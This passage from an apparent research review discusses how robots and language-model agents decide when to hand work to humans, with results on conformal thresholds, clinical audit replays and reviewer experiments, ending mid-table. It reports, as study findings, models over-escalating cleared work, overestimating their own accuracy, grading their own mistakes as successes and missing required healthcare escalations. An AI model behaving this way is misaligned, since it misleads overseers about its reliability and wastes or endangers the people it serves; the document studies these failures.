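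Each row below covers 200 test tasks with an 85% target. The safety set adds hazards, such as a plastic tray that would melt in the oven, to the ordinary kitchen tasks.

| Model and tasks | Method | Success | Help rate | Over-ask rate | Overstep rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, kitchen | KnowNo | 83.0% | 74.5% | 61.9% | 58.8% |
| | Introspective planning | 85.0% | 59.5% | 11.1% | 36.6% |
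| GPT-3.5, safety | KnowNo | 84.5% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 27.3% |
| | Introspective planning | 85.0% | 71.5% | 9.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4, kitchen | KnowNo | 83.0% | 72.0% | 47.6% | 37.5% |
| | Introspective planning | 83.0% | 60.5% | 3.2% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4, safety | KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| | Introspective planning | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |

With introspective planning, the robot asked for help less often in all four comparisons and never had a lower success rate. Nearly all the questions it avoided were unnecessary. In the ordinary kitchen tasks with GPT-4, the published percentages fit a test set with 63 unambiguous tasks. If so, unnecessary questions fell from 30 to two while total questions fell from 144 to 121, so the robot asked slightly more often about ambiguous tasks.

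KnowNo missed the 85% target in every row, and introspective planning missed it once. The largest shortfall was two points, which could easily be chance with 200 tests. The overstep rates are harder to dismiss, because introspective planning with GPT-4 was wrong in more than a fifth of the cases where it acted alone. The overall success rate of 83% to 87.5% hides this because so many of the other cases succeeded with the user's help.

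The robot sometimes failed even when it asked for help. On the safety set with GPT-4, KnowNo failed in 15.5% of cases. Mistakes made without asking account for at most eight of those percentage points (35.3% of the 22.5% of cases without a question). In the other failures, the right action was missing from the list of options it had kept. In a separate test on hazards alone, 64% of KnowNo's lists included an unsafe action.

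#### Doing without the threshold

Liang and colleagues got their best results when they dropped the conformal threshold and had the model reason about the options, then name the valid ones. With GPT-4 on the safety set, this direct method succeeded in 96.5% of cases and led to a question in 67.5%. None of the questions were needless, and the overstep rate was 3.8%. GPT-4's written answers apparently identified ambiguity much better than the probabilities it gave to the option letters.

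The direct method comes with no guarantee, but an operator could test it afterwards. Seven failures in 200 independent cases are few enough to certify a success rate of at least about 93% with 95% confidence, if the operator fixed the method before the test. But the method has no threshold that a user could tighten to reach a chosen target, such as 99%.

### When the robot cannot carry out the plan

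KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can do whatever the plan requires. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop that assumption. Their robot draws ten possible movement sequences from its control program. A world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will show, then predicts the result of each. A vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) describes the predicted results in words, and a second one scores the descriptions against the user's instruction. The options also include "none of the above".

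After the conformal threshold has removed the weak options, the robot does one of three things:

- If a single movement sequence is left, it carries it out.
- If several options are left, it asks the user a question.
- If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over the controls.

Answering a question takes the user a few seconds, while taking over means steering the arm by hand. Yuan and colleagues also changed the calibration so that the list should include every valid option, whereas KnowNo's list needs only one. If an instruction fits two bins, the robot should then ask which one the user meant instead of guessing.

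The system was calibrated on 80 scenarios with a target success rate of 85% and tested on 40, half of them with ambiguous instructions. In a task where the robot put a cup into one of two bins, it succeeded in 30 of 40 trials. It asked a person to take over in seven trials, six of them justifiably, and acted wrongly in the other three.

The robot then learned from the human corrections through a small additional network that adjusted its movements, and Yuan and colleagues recalibrated the threshold. In the next 40 trials it succeeded 34 times, exactly 85%, and never asked anyone to take over. But it acted wrongly in six trials, twice as many as before. Learning raised the success rate but also removed some requests that had prevented mistakes. With only 40 trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 72%.

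The system missed the target in the other two tasks. In a simulation where the robot placed a square nut on a peg, it succeeded in 67.5% of trials after learning. The guarantee also counts a justified request for a takeover as a correct response, and on that measure the robot reached 82.5%, just short of 85%. It also fell short when inserting a block into a hole on a real table. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the world model's poor predictions of precise contact between objects. Their guarantee depends on those predictions being right.

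People had to steer the arm for 5% to 6% of the time in all three tasks, compared with 6% to 20% when a person watched the robot and intervened at will. When the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed, people steered for 16% to 27% of the time. These percentages are not comparable with KnowNo's help rates because they measure time within a run, and a question to the user counts as a single time step. Since half the instructions were ambiguous, a robot that worked as intended would still question the user in about half the trials.

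#### Detecting trouble in the movements themselves

Many newer robots act without a written plan. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into a string of tokens that encode arm movements, so there is no short list of options to narrow down. Its errors also tend to build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from a carrot.

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small network that uses the model's uncertainty about each token to predict whether the robot currently needs help. They compared two kinds of training data. For the first, an expert marked every step where the robot was making no progress. For the second, they recorded only whether each run succeeded, which takes much less work.

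The detector trained on expert labels requested help at 47% of steps in failed runs and 5% of steps in successful runs, which amounts to 0.7 needless requests per successful run. The detector trained on outcomes requested help at 10.5% of steps in failed runs and under 1% in successful ones, but its first request in a failed run came about two steps later than the other detector's.

Karli and colleagues also tested conformal thresholds designed to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help. The version based on the spread of the token probabilities met that target under familiar conditions, catching 82% of those steps, but only about a third of its requests for help were justified. The detector trained on expert labels caught nearly as many (78%), and 80% of its requests were justified. When Karli and colleagues scored entire runs instead of steps, the conformal threshold set from expert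 labels flagged every run.

The guarantee did not hold for new objects and positions. In those conditions, a conformal threshold set from run outcomes caught only about 10% of the steps that needed help, and even the detector trained on expert labels caught only 43%. The experiments measured only detection, and nobody answered the requests for help, so the success rate the robot would have reached with help is unknown.

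### Setting the threshold on complete runs

R2-VLA, the control system from Liu and colleagues, combines a learned uncertainty signal with a success target. At each decision point, it retrieves four expert demonstrations that resemble the current scene and proposes a movement. A small added network estimates how far that movement is from what an expert would do. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the expert acts instead.

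An error in one movement may be harmless or ruin the task, so the size of the error doesn't directly determine the success rate. Liu and colleagues therefore choose the threshold by applying Learn then Test to complete runs.

They tested the system in simulation with three control models and four sets of tasks. Each cell gives the success rate, the target in brackets, and the share of decision points at which the robot asked:

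| Tasks | MiniVLA | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 67.1% (65%), asked 17.0% | 83.2% (80%), asked 44.6% | 79.3% (75%), asked 31.8% |
| Object | 77.4% (65%), asked 16.9% | 78.9% (80%), asked 43.2% | 76.5% (75%), asked 30.1% |
| Goal | 71.0% (65%), asked 14.4% | 83.1% (80%), asked 41.7% | 78.4% (75%), asked 26.8% |
| Long | 35.7% (35%), asked 34.9% | 42.7% (40%), asked 66.3% | 40.2% (40%), asked 44.6% |

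The robot missed its target in one of the 12 settings, by about one percentage point. But the targets were modest, mostly five to ten points above the robot's success rate alone. On the long tasks, the expert made two thirds of the decisions for π0-FAST, but 57% of the runs still failed. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the expert succeeds alone, so it is unclear whether the expert failed too or the robot had already spoiled those runs.

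They also don't report the share of tasks that involved a request, which is probably close to 100% for π0-FAST. If a task had ten decision points and the robot had an independent 43% chance of asking at each one, it would finish fewer than one task in 200 without a request.

Unlike Ren and colleagues, they compared their system with asking for help at random. With π0-FAST, success averaged 62.8% without help, 65.5% when the robot asked at random, and 72.0% when it asked equally often but used the learned signal to decide when. The signal therefore accounts for most of the gain. On the object tasks, random help lowered success slightly, from 72.0% to 70.8%.

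A better signal also reduced the number of requests. π0-FAST asked at 49% of decision points with the learned signal. With thresholds based on the spread of the model's action probabilities, it asked at 59% and succeeded less often. Part of the improvement came from showing the added network misleading demonstrations during training, such as one from a similar scene with a different goal. Without these, the robot asked at 62% of decision points.

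The guarantee is less convincing than the table suggests. To certify 80% success with 200 calibration runs and ten thresholds, the test allows at most 25 failures, a success rate of at least 87.5%. But the chosen thresholds for π0-FAST achieved 79% to 83% on the three sets with that target. A threshold with a true success rate of 83% would pass the test about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 79% would pass about 0.1% of the time. Either the calibration tasks were easier than the test tasks, or the test was applied less strictly than described. A correctly certified threshold would probably have required more human help.

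#### Storing the expert's corrections

Each time the expert acts, R2-VLA saves the scene and the correction. At the end of a round, it adds them to the demonstrations the robot can retrieve, so the robot may not need the expert in a similar scene later. With π0-FAST, the help rate fell and the success rate rose over successive rounds on all four sets of tasks. After the first update, the robot met or exceeded its targets in every round.

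The robot can learn this way without anyone retraining the control model, but each round still requires the fresh calibration described earlier. The right threshold rose on some sets of tasks and fell on others, so an operator could not simply loosen it as the robot gained experience.

### The helper, the hardware and the mix of tasks

All of these guarantees depend on the quality of the help. Ren and colleagues assume that the user always answers faithfully. For multi-step tasks where several actions are acceptable, their proof also requires the user to pick the acceptable action that the model ranked highest. If users in the kitchen had answered 5% of the questions wrongly, plan success would have fallen from 87% to about 84%, below the target.

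The control program that stands in for R2-VLA's expert learned from all 50 demonstrations of each task, including the ten that Liu and colleagues reserved for evaluation. Its help may therefore have been better than it would be on unfamiliar tasks. A person might also be unable to take over for single movements scattered through a run.

KnowNo's guarantee also covers only the plan. It assumes that the text description lists the right objects and that the arm can do what the plan requires. In the kitchen, the robot planned correctly in 87% of cases but completed only 76%, nine points below the user's target. About one correct plan in eight failed in execution. At that rate, even if the robot had asked for help in every case and always received the right plan, it would have completed only about 87% of tasks, so asking more often could not have brought it to 90%.

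R2-VLA accounts for motor errors because each of its calibration runs ends with the whole task succeeding or failing. Those runs took place in a simulator, however. With a physical robot, an operator would have to reset the scene before each run.

The mix of instructions also affects the help rate. Ren and colleagues made many of their test instructions ambiguous, and in a further experiment with two robot arms, they made all of them ambiguous. In that experiment, the robot asked for help in 92% of cases and planned correctly in 84%, one percentage point below its target.

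Liang and colleagues tested clear and ambiguous instructions separately. With GPT-4 and an 85% target, KnowNo asked for help in 36.5% of the clear cases and 85.5% of the ambiguous ones. In a home where one instruction in ten is ambiguous, it would ask for help on about 41% of tasks. Their direct method asked in 1% of the clear cases and 90.5% of the ambiguous ones, so in the same home it would ask on about 10% of tasks. When most instructions are clear, the help rate therefore depends mainly on how often the robot asks about the clear ones.

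## Replay studies: language model agents on recorded cases

Agents that hand off only after finishing a case are much cheaper to test than robots that ask for help halfway, because an evaluator can replay saved runs on cases with known answers. A replay has four steps:

1. Run the agent on every case, and save its answer and confidence score.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. For each threshold, count the cases the agent would have kept, the errors among them, and the cases a human would have received.
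4. Add the human's results if someone has measured them, or else assume a review success rate.

The evaluator should choose the threshold on one part of the cases and test it on the rest, because a threshold can succeed by luck on the cases used to choose it.

### Sixteen agents on 750 clinical audits

In September 2026 Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI, published a replay of 750 clinical audits like the one about kidney injury. They ran 16 agents on every case, which gave 12,000 saved verdicts, nearly all with a confidence percentage. They used 375 cases to choose each agent's threshold and the rest to test it. No clinician reviewed any cases. Instead, the researchers assumed that clinicians would settle 90% of the handed-off cases correctly.

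For a 76% target, each agent's threshold was the one with the fewest hand-offs that reached 81% success on the first half of the cases. The threshold qualified if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on the agent's success in the second half was at least 76%. Across 31 targets and 16 agents, 95% of the thresholds qualified with this five-point margin, compared with only 46% without it.

On the first half, the agents' accuracy without any review ranged from 65.9% to 75.7%, and their AUROC from 0.56 to 0.71. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. Qwen-3.7-Plus had one of the lowest accuracies and the best ranking. The table shows eight of the 16 agents:

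| Agent | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Hand-off rate for a 76% target | System success on the second half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 22.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 21.3% | 84.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9%, did not qualify | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% |
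| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 0.71 | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 0.68 | 33.9% | 80.9% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 differ in accuracy by only 0.3 points, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review to qualify at the same target. If either agent had chosen cases to hand off at random, it would have had to hand off just under half of them to reach 81% on the first half. Using confidence scores to choose them reduced the share needing review by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and about nine for GPT-5.4.

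But the near-tie in accuracy was partly luck. The published breakdown by verdict implies that on the second half, Sonnet 5 was right in 75.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 69.3%. This gap explains part of Sonnet 5's higher final success, but it doesn't affect the comparison of hand-off rates, because Chatrath and colleagues had already fixed the thresholds.

#### Coarse scores

The operator had few thresholds to choose from with Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the model gave only five different confidence values on the first half of the cases. GPT-5.4-mini gave 36 across the whole study. One of Gemini's thresholds handed off about a third of the cases, but its success rate on the first half fell short of 81%. No other threshold that left any cases to the model did better, so the procedure sent every case to a clinician. Gemini's success rate was therefore the 90% that Chatrath and colleagues had assumed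 for clinicians.

The rejected setting would have met the 76% target on the second half, where it handed off 33.6% of cases and reached a success rate of 83.8%, with a lower bound of 80.8%. With a finer score, the operator could have handed off slightly more than a third of the cases instead of all of them.

Coarse scores also distort comparisons at a single target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its errors better. Yet Qwen handed off almost twice as many cases, because its next usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Opus 5's hand-off rate jumped from 0.8% at a 71% target to 22.4% at 76% and 37.9% at 80%.

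#### An agent that kept too much

GLM-5.2 handed off the fewest cases and was the only agent that failed to qualify at 76%. Its accuracy without review fell from 75.7% on the first half to about 71.5% on the second, so a threshold that had looked safe on the first half left almost no margin on the second. It kept 334 of the 375 cases and got 249 right. Including the clinicians' assumed results, the success rate was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%.

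This threshold would have failed even with better clinicians, because they would have seen only 41 cases. Settling all 41 correctly would have raised the lower bound to only about 73.6%. To qualify, GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of 7.5 points instead of five, which would have raised its hand-off rate to 32%.

### Targets near the reviewers' own accuracy

In this replay, no threshold can raise system success above the 90% assumed for clinicians, because the agents were less than 90% accurate on the cases they kept at every level of coverage.

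Once the target reaches 85%, every agent hands off more than 90% of its cases, mostly because of the five-point margin. The procedure then requires a threshold that reaches 90% on the first half, which an agent can achieve only by handing off nearly everything. Without the margin, 15 of the 16 agents could have reached an estimated 85% on the second half with hand-off rates between 29.6% and 84.5%. Those figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from picking the best threshold after seeing the results.

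The assumption about clinicians has a large effect at lower targets too. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other values:

| Assumed review success rate | Average hand-off rate over all agents and targets |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 38.9% |

With clinicians who are right 80% of the time, no agent that kept any cases could qualify above 77.5%.

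Perfect clinicians would remove the ceiling, but a target close to 100% would still require many hand-offs. When GPT-5.5 kept the half of the cases it was most confident about, it got 83.7% of them right. If perfect clinicians handled the other half, the system would succeed in about 92% of cases. The bell-curve formula from the earlier worked example predicts almost the same accuracy for the kept half, and it gives a hand-off rate of about 65% for a 95% target and 90% for a 99% target.

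Newer models have come out since the study, so these rates do not describe the best agents available. A more accurate agent would need fewer hand-offs to reach each of these targets. Accuracy and AUROC were not correlated, which suggests that an operator cannot count on a more accurate agent to rank cases better as well.

#### Stricter success and less reliable verdicts

The hand-off rates also depend on what counts as success. In 21.9% of the runs, the agent's investigation had a disqualifying defect, though the verdict was sometimes right. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average hand-off rate rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, two Gemini Flash models went from handing off about 38% of cases to handing off all of them. The paper's text describes Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 as undeployable under this rule, but its detailed results show both qualifying,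 at hand-off rates of 41.6% and 46.9%.

The agents' confidence did not reflect the difference in accuracy between their "yes" and "no" verdicts. Across all 16 agents, 85.6% of "yes" verdicts were right but only 65.7% of "no" verdicts were, although average confidence was 89% for both. "Indeterminate" verdicts were right only about half the time.

Chatrath and colleagues tested a rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician, however confident the agent was, and applied a threshold to the rest. The rule lowered the average hand-off rate from 53.0% to 48.9%, although they had included it as a bad example and expected it to waste clinicians' time. It works only as long as "indeterminate" verdicts remain unreliable, so an operator would have to check it again after changing the agent or the mix of cases.

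### Agents that decide for themselves when to hand off

In the clinical replay, the evaluator sets the threshold, but an agent working without one has to decide for itself whether to act or ask. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured the thresholds eight language models use for this choice. It used records of real decisions, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a user preferred.

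Each model received a case and a hint from a simple statistical rule, including how often the rule is right. For example, the hint might say that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose either to act on it or to escalate to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy and found where it crossed 50%:

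| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half its cases |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A value over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were always right. Some models' actual escalation rates rose and fell irregularly, so the values are rough, but the differences between models are still large enough to matter. At 85% accuracy, GPT-5-mini would usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate, although they belong to the same family. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold, so an operator who switches models may get a very different hand-off rate from the same instructions.

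DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Overconfidence did not always lead to too few hand-offs. Mixtral's inferred estimate was 97%, but it still escalated more readily than almost any other model.

#### Prompting and fine-tuning

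They next tried to move the threshold by telling the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation. At that ratio, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. Each figure below is the share of cases in which the model made the cheaper choice:

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
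| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen only if it also reasoned before deciding. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice in almost every test, including those on film preferences, which they had left out of the training data.

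But Qwen had learned to do a calculation, not to judge its own accuracy. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and continued as before. Its share of right choices fell to about 84% across all cost ratios, and to between 48% and 68% at the four-to-one ratio. This training does not produce a confidence score, so it is useful to an operator who already has a good one and wants the agent to act on it.

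#### Rewards for guessing

Standard training may make language models less likely to express uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a student facing a hard exam. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer, a blank or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests therefore favour models that guess.

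The proposed remedy is to score the main benchmarks differently. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost four and abstaining scored zero, for example, answering would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 80%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of this argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that confident falsehoods are not inevitable, since a model can abstain when uncertain.

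The argument plausibly explains overconfident answers, but not all the escalation results. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B escalated too much when they had an explicit choice, so a habit of guessing on tests does not always carry over to hand-offs. An external threshold also only needs a score that is lower when the model is wrong, and a model that always guesses instead of saying "I don't know" could still provide one.

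#### Missed hand-offs in healthcare

Stated confidence barely provided such a score in an audit of five small open models. For *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 short healthcare episodes based on 40 scenarios. In each episode, the model had to answer, ask for clarification, decline, or escalate to a human. Some versions left out a key fact, contained a contradiction, or added a warning sign after the request.

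The models' average confidence was between 83% and 95% and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. The AUROC ranged from 0.48, about the same as a coin flip, to 0.77. When Zheng and colleagues searched for a confidence threshold that would improve the decisions on a practice set, the best one changed nothing for any of the five models.

Even with a prompt that warned them about missing and conflicting information, the models missed between 32% and 97% of the required escalations. In many failures, the model identified the danger but responded too weakly. Gemma-3-4B, for example, named the signs of an overactive thyroid in a patient who wanted a refill of thyroid medication, but requested clarification instead of escalating. The warning prompt reduced the share of required escalations that Gemma-3-4B made from 64% to 52%, because the model requested clarification more often.

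When Zheng and colleagues added simple rules that search the text for warning signs and contradictions, missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%. But the rules depended on exact wording. They caught all 30 phrases they were written for and none of 30 paraphrases, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath".

The largest of these models has 9.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and one author decided what the right action was in every episode. The audit is therefore weak evidence about the best current agents, but it does show that a model can describe a risk correctly and still not hand off the case.

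### Better confidence scores

In other replays, stated confidence was also a poor guide during a task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs.

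*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a similar result. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 before any special training. Token entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, reached 0.74, but a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's text reached 0.77. Training the agents to predict their own success did not measurably improve the choice of which whole tasks to keep.

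Asking models before the work starts doesn't solve the problem either. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a description of a computer task and estimated their chance of completing it. All overestimated it, by 13 to 41 percentage points. An operator who took these estimates literally would hand off too few tasks.

The most successful of the new methods gives a model access to its own record. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, store each finished task with the model's stated confidence and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the method works as follows:

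1. The model finishes the task, reviews its work and states its confidence.
2. The program finds the 50 most similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded.
3. The model reads these past cases, names any mistake it keeps making, and states its confidence again.
4. The final score is the average of the past success rate and the new confidence.

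If a model's stated confidence is 90% on a kind of task it has gotten right 60% of the time, the second step lowers the score. On AppWorld, where agents carry out errands in simulated apps, the average AUROC over four models rose from 0.72 with stated confidence to 0.86. The gain was smaller on software repairs, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose only from 0.794 to 0.796.

For Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, setting aside the least confident 10% of tasks raised the success rate on the rest from 80.5% to 89.2%. A perfect ranking would have raised it to 89.4%, so nearly all the tasks set aside were failures. If a human completed all of those tasks correctly, the overall success rate would be about 90%. By the bell-curve formula, reaching 99% would require handing off roughly 50% of tasks.

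The method needs a grader other than the model itself for the past tasks. A separate language model that agreed with the true grades 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. When the model graded itself, the scores were worse than with no grades, because it marked its confident mistakes as successes. Human reviews of handed-off cases already give an operator some independent grades but, as with recalibration, the operator also needs grades for a sample of the cases the agent kept.

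*System Switch* (2026) measured how a better confidence ranking affects accuracy. In this replay, a fast model passed the 30% of decisions it was least sure of to a slower reasoning model. Compared with passing on a random 30%, this raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for a fast model with an AUROC of 0.89 and by five points for one with 0.77, but made no difference at about 0.60. The AUROCs in the clinical replay ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, so most of those agents were in the range where a better confidence score could save a lot of human work.

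#### Narrow models

A model trained for a single task can rank its errors much better than the general agents in the clinical replay rank theirs. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to read reports of medical trials. Given a treatment, a comparison and an outcome, it classifies the outcome as significantly increased, significantly decreased or neither.

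The model answered 7.3% of 1,218 test questions incorrectly. Among the 80% of answers it was most confident about, 2.6% were wrong, and the 35% it was most confident about contained no errors. The least confident fifth contained 64 of the model's 89 errors, or 72%. GPT-5.5 would have had to hand off half of its clinical audits to catch about two thirds of its errors.

The comparison somewhat favors Li's model over the general agents. Li's model chooses among three answers and is given preselected text, whereas the audit agents must search a patient's record themselves. The test answers have also been public since 2019, so the base model may have been trained on some of them.

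Models with specialised training can still have high error rates. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) built a model that sorts orthopaedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. It kept a case only if its confidence was high, the symptoms supported its answer, and the language raised no concerns. On 5,000 records, it was 71.5% accurate over all cases and 84.4% accurate on the 72.3% it kept. If a human had classified the rest correctly, about 11% of all records would still have been misclassified.

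### The missing reviewer

Replay shows which cases a human would receive, but not how well the human would do on them. The 90% human success rate assumed in the clinical replay may be too high for the difficult cases that an agent hands off.

Li tested this with Gemma 4 31B, a larger general model, as the second reader. Gemma answered 87.5% of all the trial questions correctly. But when Li's model passed it the least confident 20% of the questions, combined accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.7%. These figures imply that Gemma got only about 69% of those questions right, compared with about 74% for Li's model. A forecast that applied Gemma's overall accuracy to those questions would have wrongly predicted an improvement.

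Clinicians might not lose as much accuracy on hard cases as Gemma did. But if their success rate fell by the same 19 points, from 90% to 71%, only Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 would still qualify for the 76% target, out of the 14 agents that qualified in the clinical replay while keeping some cases. Chatrath and colleagues calculated the lowest review success rate at which each threshold would still qualify. GPT-5.6-Luna would fail at any rate below 89%.

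The agent's verdict could also influence the clinician. If she reads the agent's report before opening the patient's record, a confident but wrong report may lead her to make mistakes she would not have made alone, but a report may also point her to evidence she would have missed. The saved runs cannot show which effect is larger.

Replay studies also can't show what would happen if the agent asked for help partway through. Suppose an audit agent picks the wrong baseline for a patient's creatinine and then reaches a wrong verdict. In the replay, this counts as a failed run that needs a full review. If the agent had asked a clinician about the baseline when it was unsure, a short answer might have corrected the rest of the audit. But the agent might also have interrupted the clinician to ask about a detail that made no difference.

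Lin and colleagues argue that the score for such a decision should estimate how much stepping in now would improve the outcome, not how likely the run is to fail. An agent may be almost certain to fail because the record lacks a fact that nobody can supply, in which case asking the clinician would not help. To estimate the benefit, an evaluator has to run the task both with and without the human's answer.

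## Experiments with the people who receive the cases

Experiments can measure how accurate people are on handed-off cases, whereas a replay has to use an assumed figure, such as the 90% in the clinical replay. The experiments show that people often struggle with the same cases as the model, and that their accuracy depends on what the system tells them and which cases it sends.

Handing off decisions can lower overall accuracy instead of raising it if the reviewer is slightly less accurate than the model on those decisions. In a simulation with an environmental classifier, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) handed off 44% of decisions because missed problems had serious consequences. The model alone would have been right on 93% of those decisions. A simulated reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy from 92.7% to 93.6%, but one who was right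 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%.

### Errors that people and models share

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) uses photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often set the cameras off, so someone has to separate the photographs that show an animal from the empty ones. Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of the images and the model on 97.2%. If each image had gone to whichever of the two was right, accuracy would have been 99.4%.

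These three figures also show how well the volunteers did on the model's mistakes. The model was wrong on 2.8% of images, and ideal routing would have corrected 2.2 percentage points of that. The volunteers were therefore right on about 79% of the images the model got wrong, well below their 96.1% on all images. The model and the volunteers were both wrong on 0.6% of images, over five times the 0.11% expected if their errors were unrelated.

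Ideal routing would have to hand off at least 2.2% of images and pick the right ones. Bondi and colleagues' actual system hands off every image whose score falls within one range, where the model is least reliable. They searched for the range that gave the highest accuracy at each hand-off rate, and chose a rate of 1%. They estimated that this would cut the monthly human work from 302 hours to at most three.

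On about 150,000 test images, the system handed off 1,297. The model was right on 57.7% of these and on 97.8% of the rest. Even a perfect reviewer would have raised overall accuracy only from about 97.5% to 97.8%, because most of the model's errors had scores outside the range that triggered a handoff.

### What the system tells the reviewer

Bondi and colleagues then showed handed-off images to 198 people recruited online. Each person judged 80 images, 20 with each of four messages. By design, the model was right on exactly half of the images.

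| Message shown with the image | Participants' accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the published averages.)

Telling people that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that participants expected a hard image and concentrated more. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their accuracy by about 2.4 points on average.

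The prediction did harm because wrong predictions changed more answers than right ones. Compared with no message, a prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it got wrong. Participants already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so it had fewer answers left to improve.

With effects of that size, showing the prediction would help only if the model were right on more than 63% of the handed-off cases, and the wildlife model was right on only 57.7%. But an operator with a stricter target hands off many cases that the model has right. Showing the predictions might then raise average accuracy, but it would also make reviewers more likely to accept the model's errors.

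The experiment also allows a rough estimate of the review success rate. When they did not see a prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images the model had right and 50.5% of those it had wrong. Weighting these figures by the model's 57.7% accuracy on all handed-off images gives about 60%. Each 100 hand-offs to these participants would therefore add only about two right answers, whereas a forecast based on the volunteers' 96.1% would have been 38. The participants were new to the task, so experienced volunteers might do better.

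#### Clinicians and withheld predictions

Telling people that a model has deferred can also change which mistakes they make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient could have any combination of the three.

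Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. In the second part, 125 clinicians saw all the model's predictions. For the other 134, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers only the decisions on which the system would withhold a prediction:

| What the clinician saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
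| --- | --- | --- | --- |
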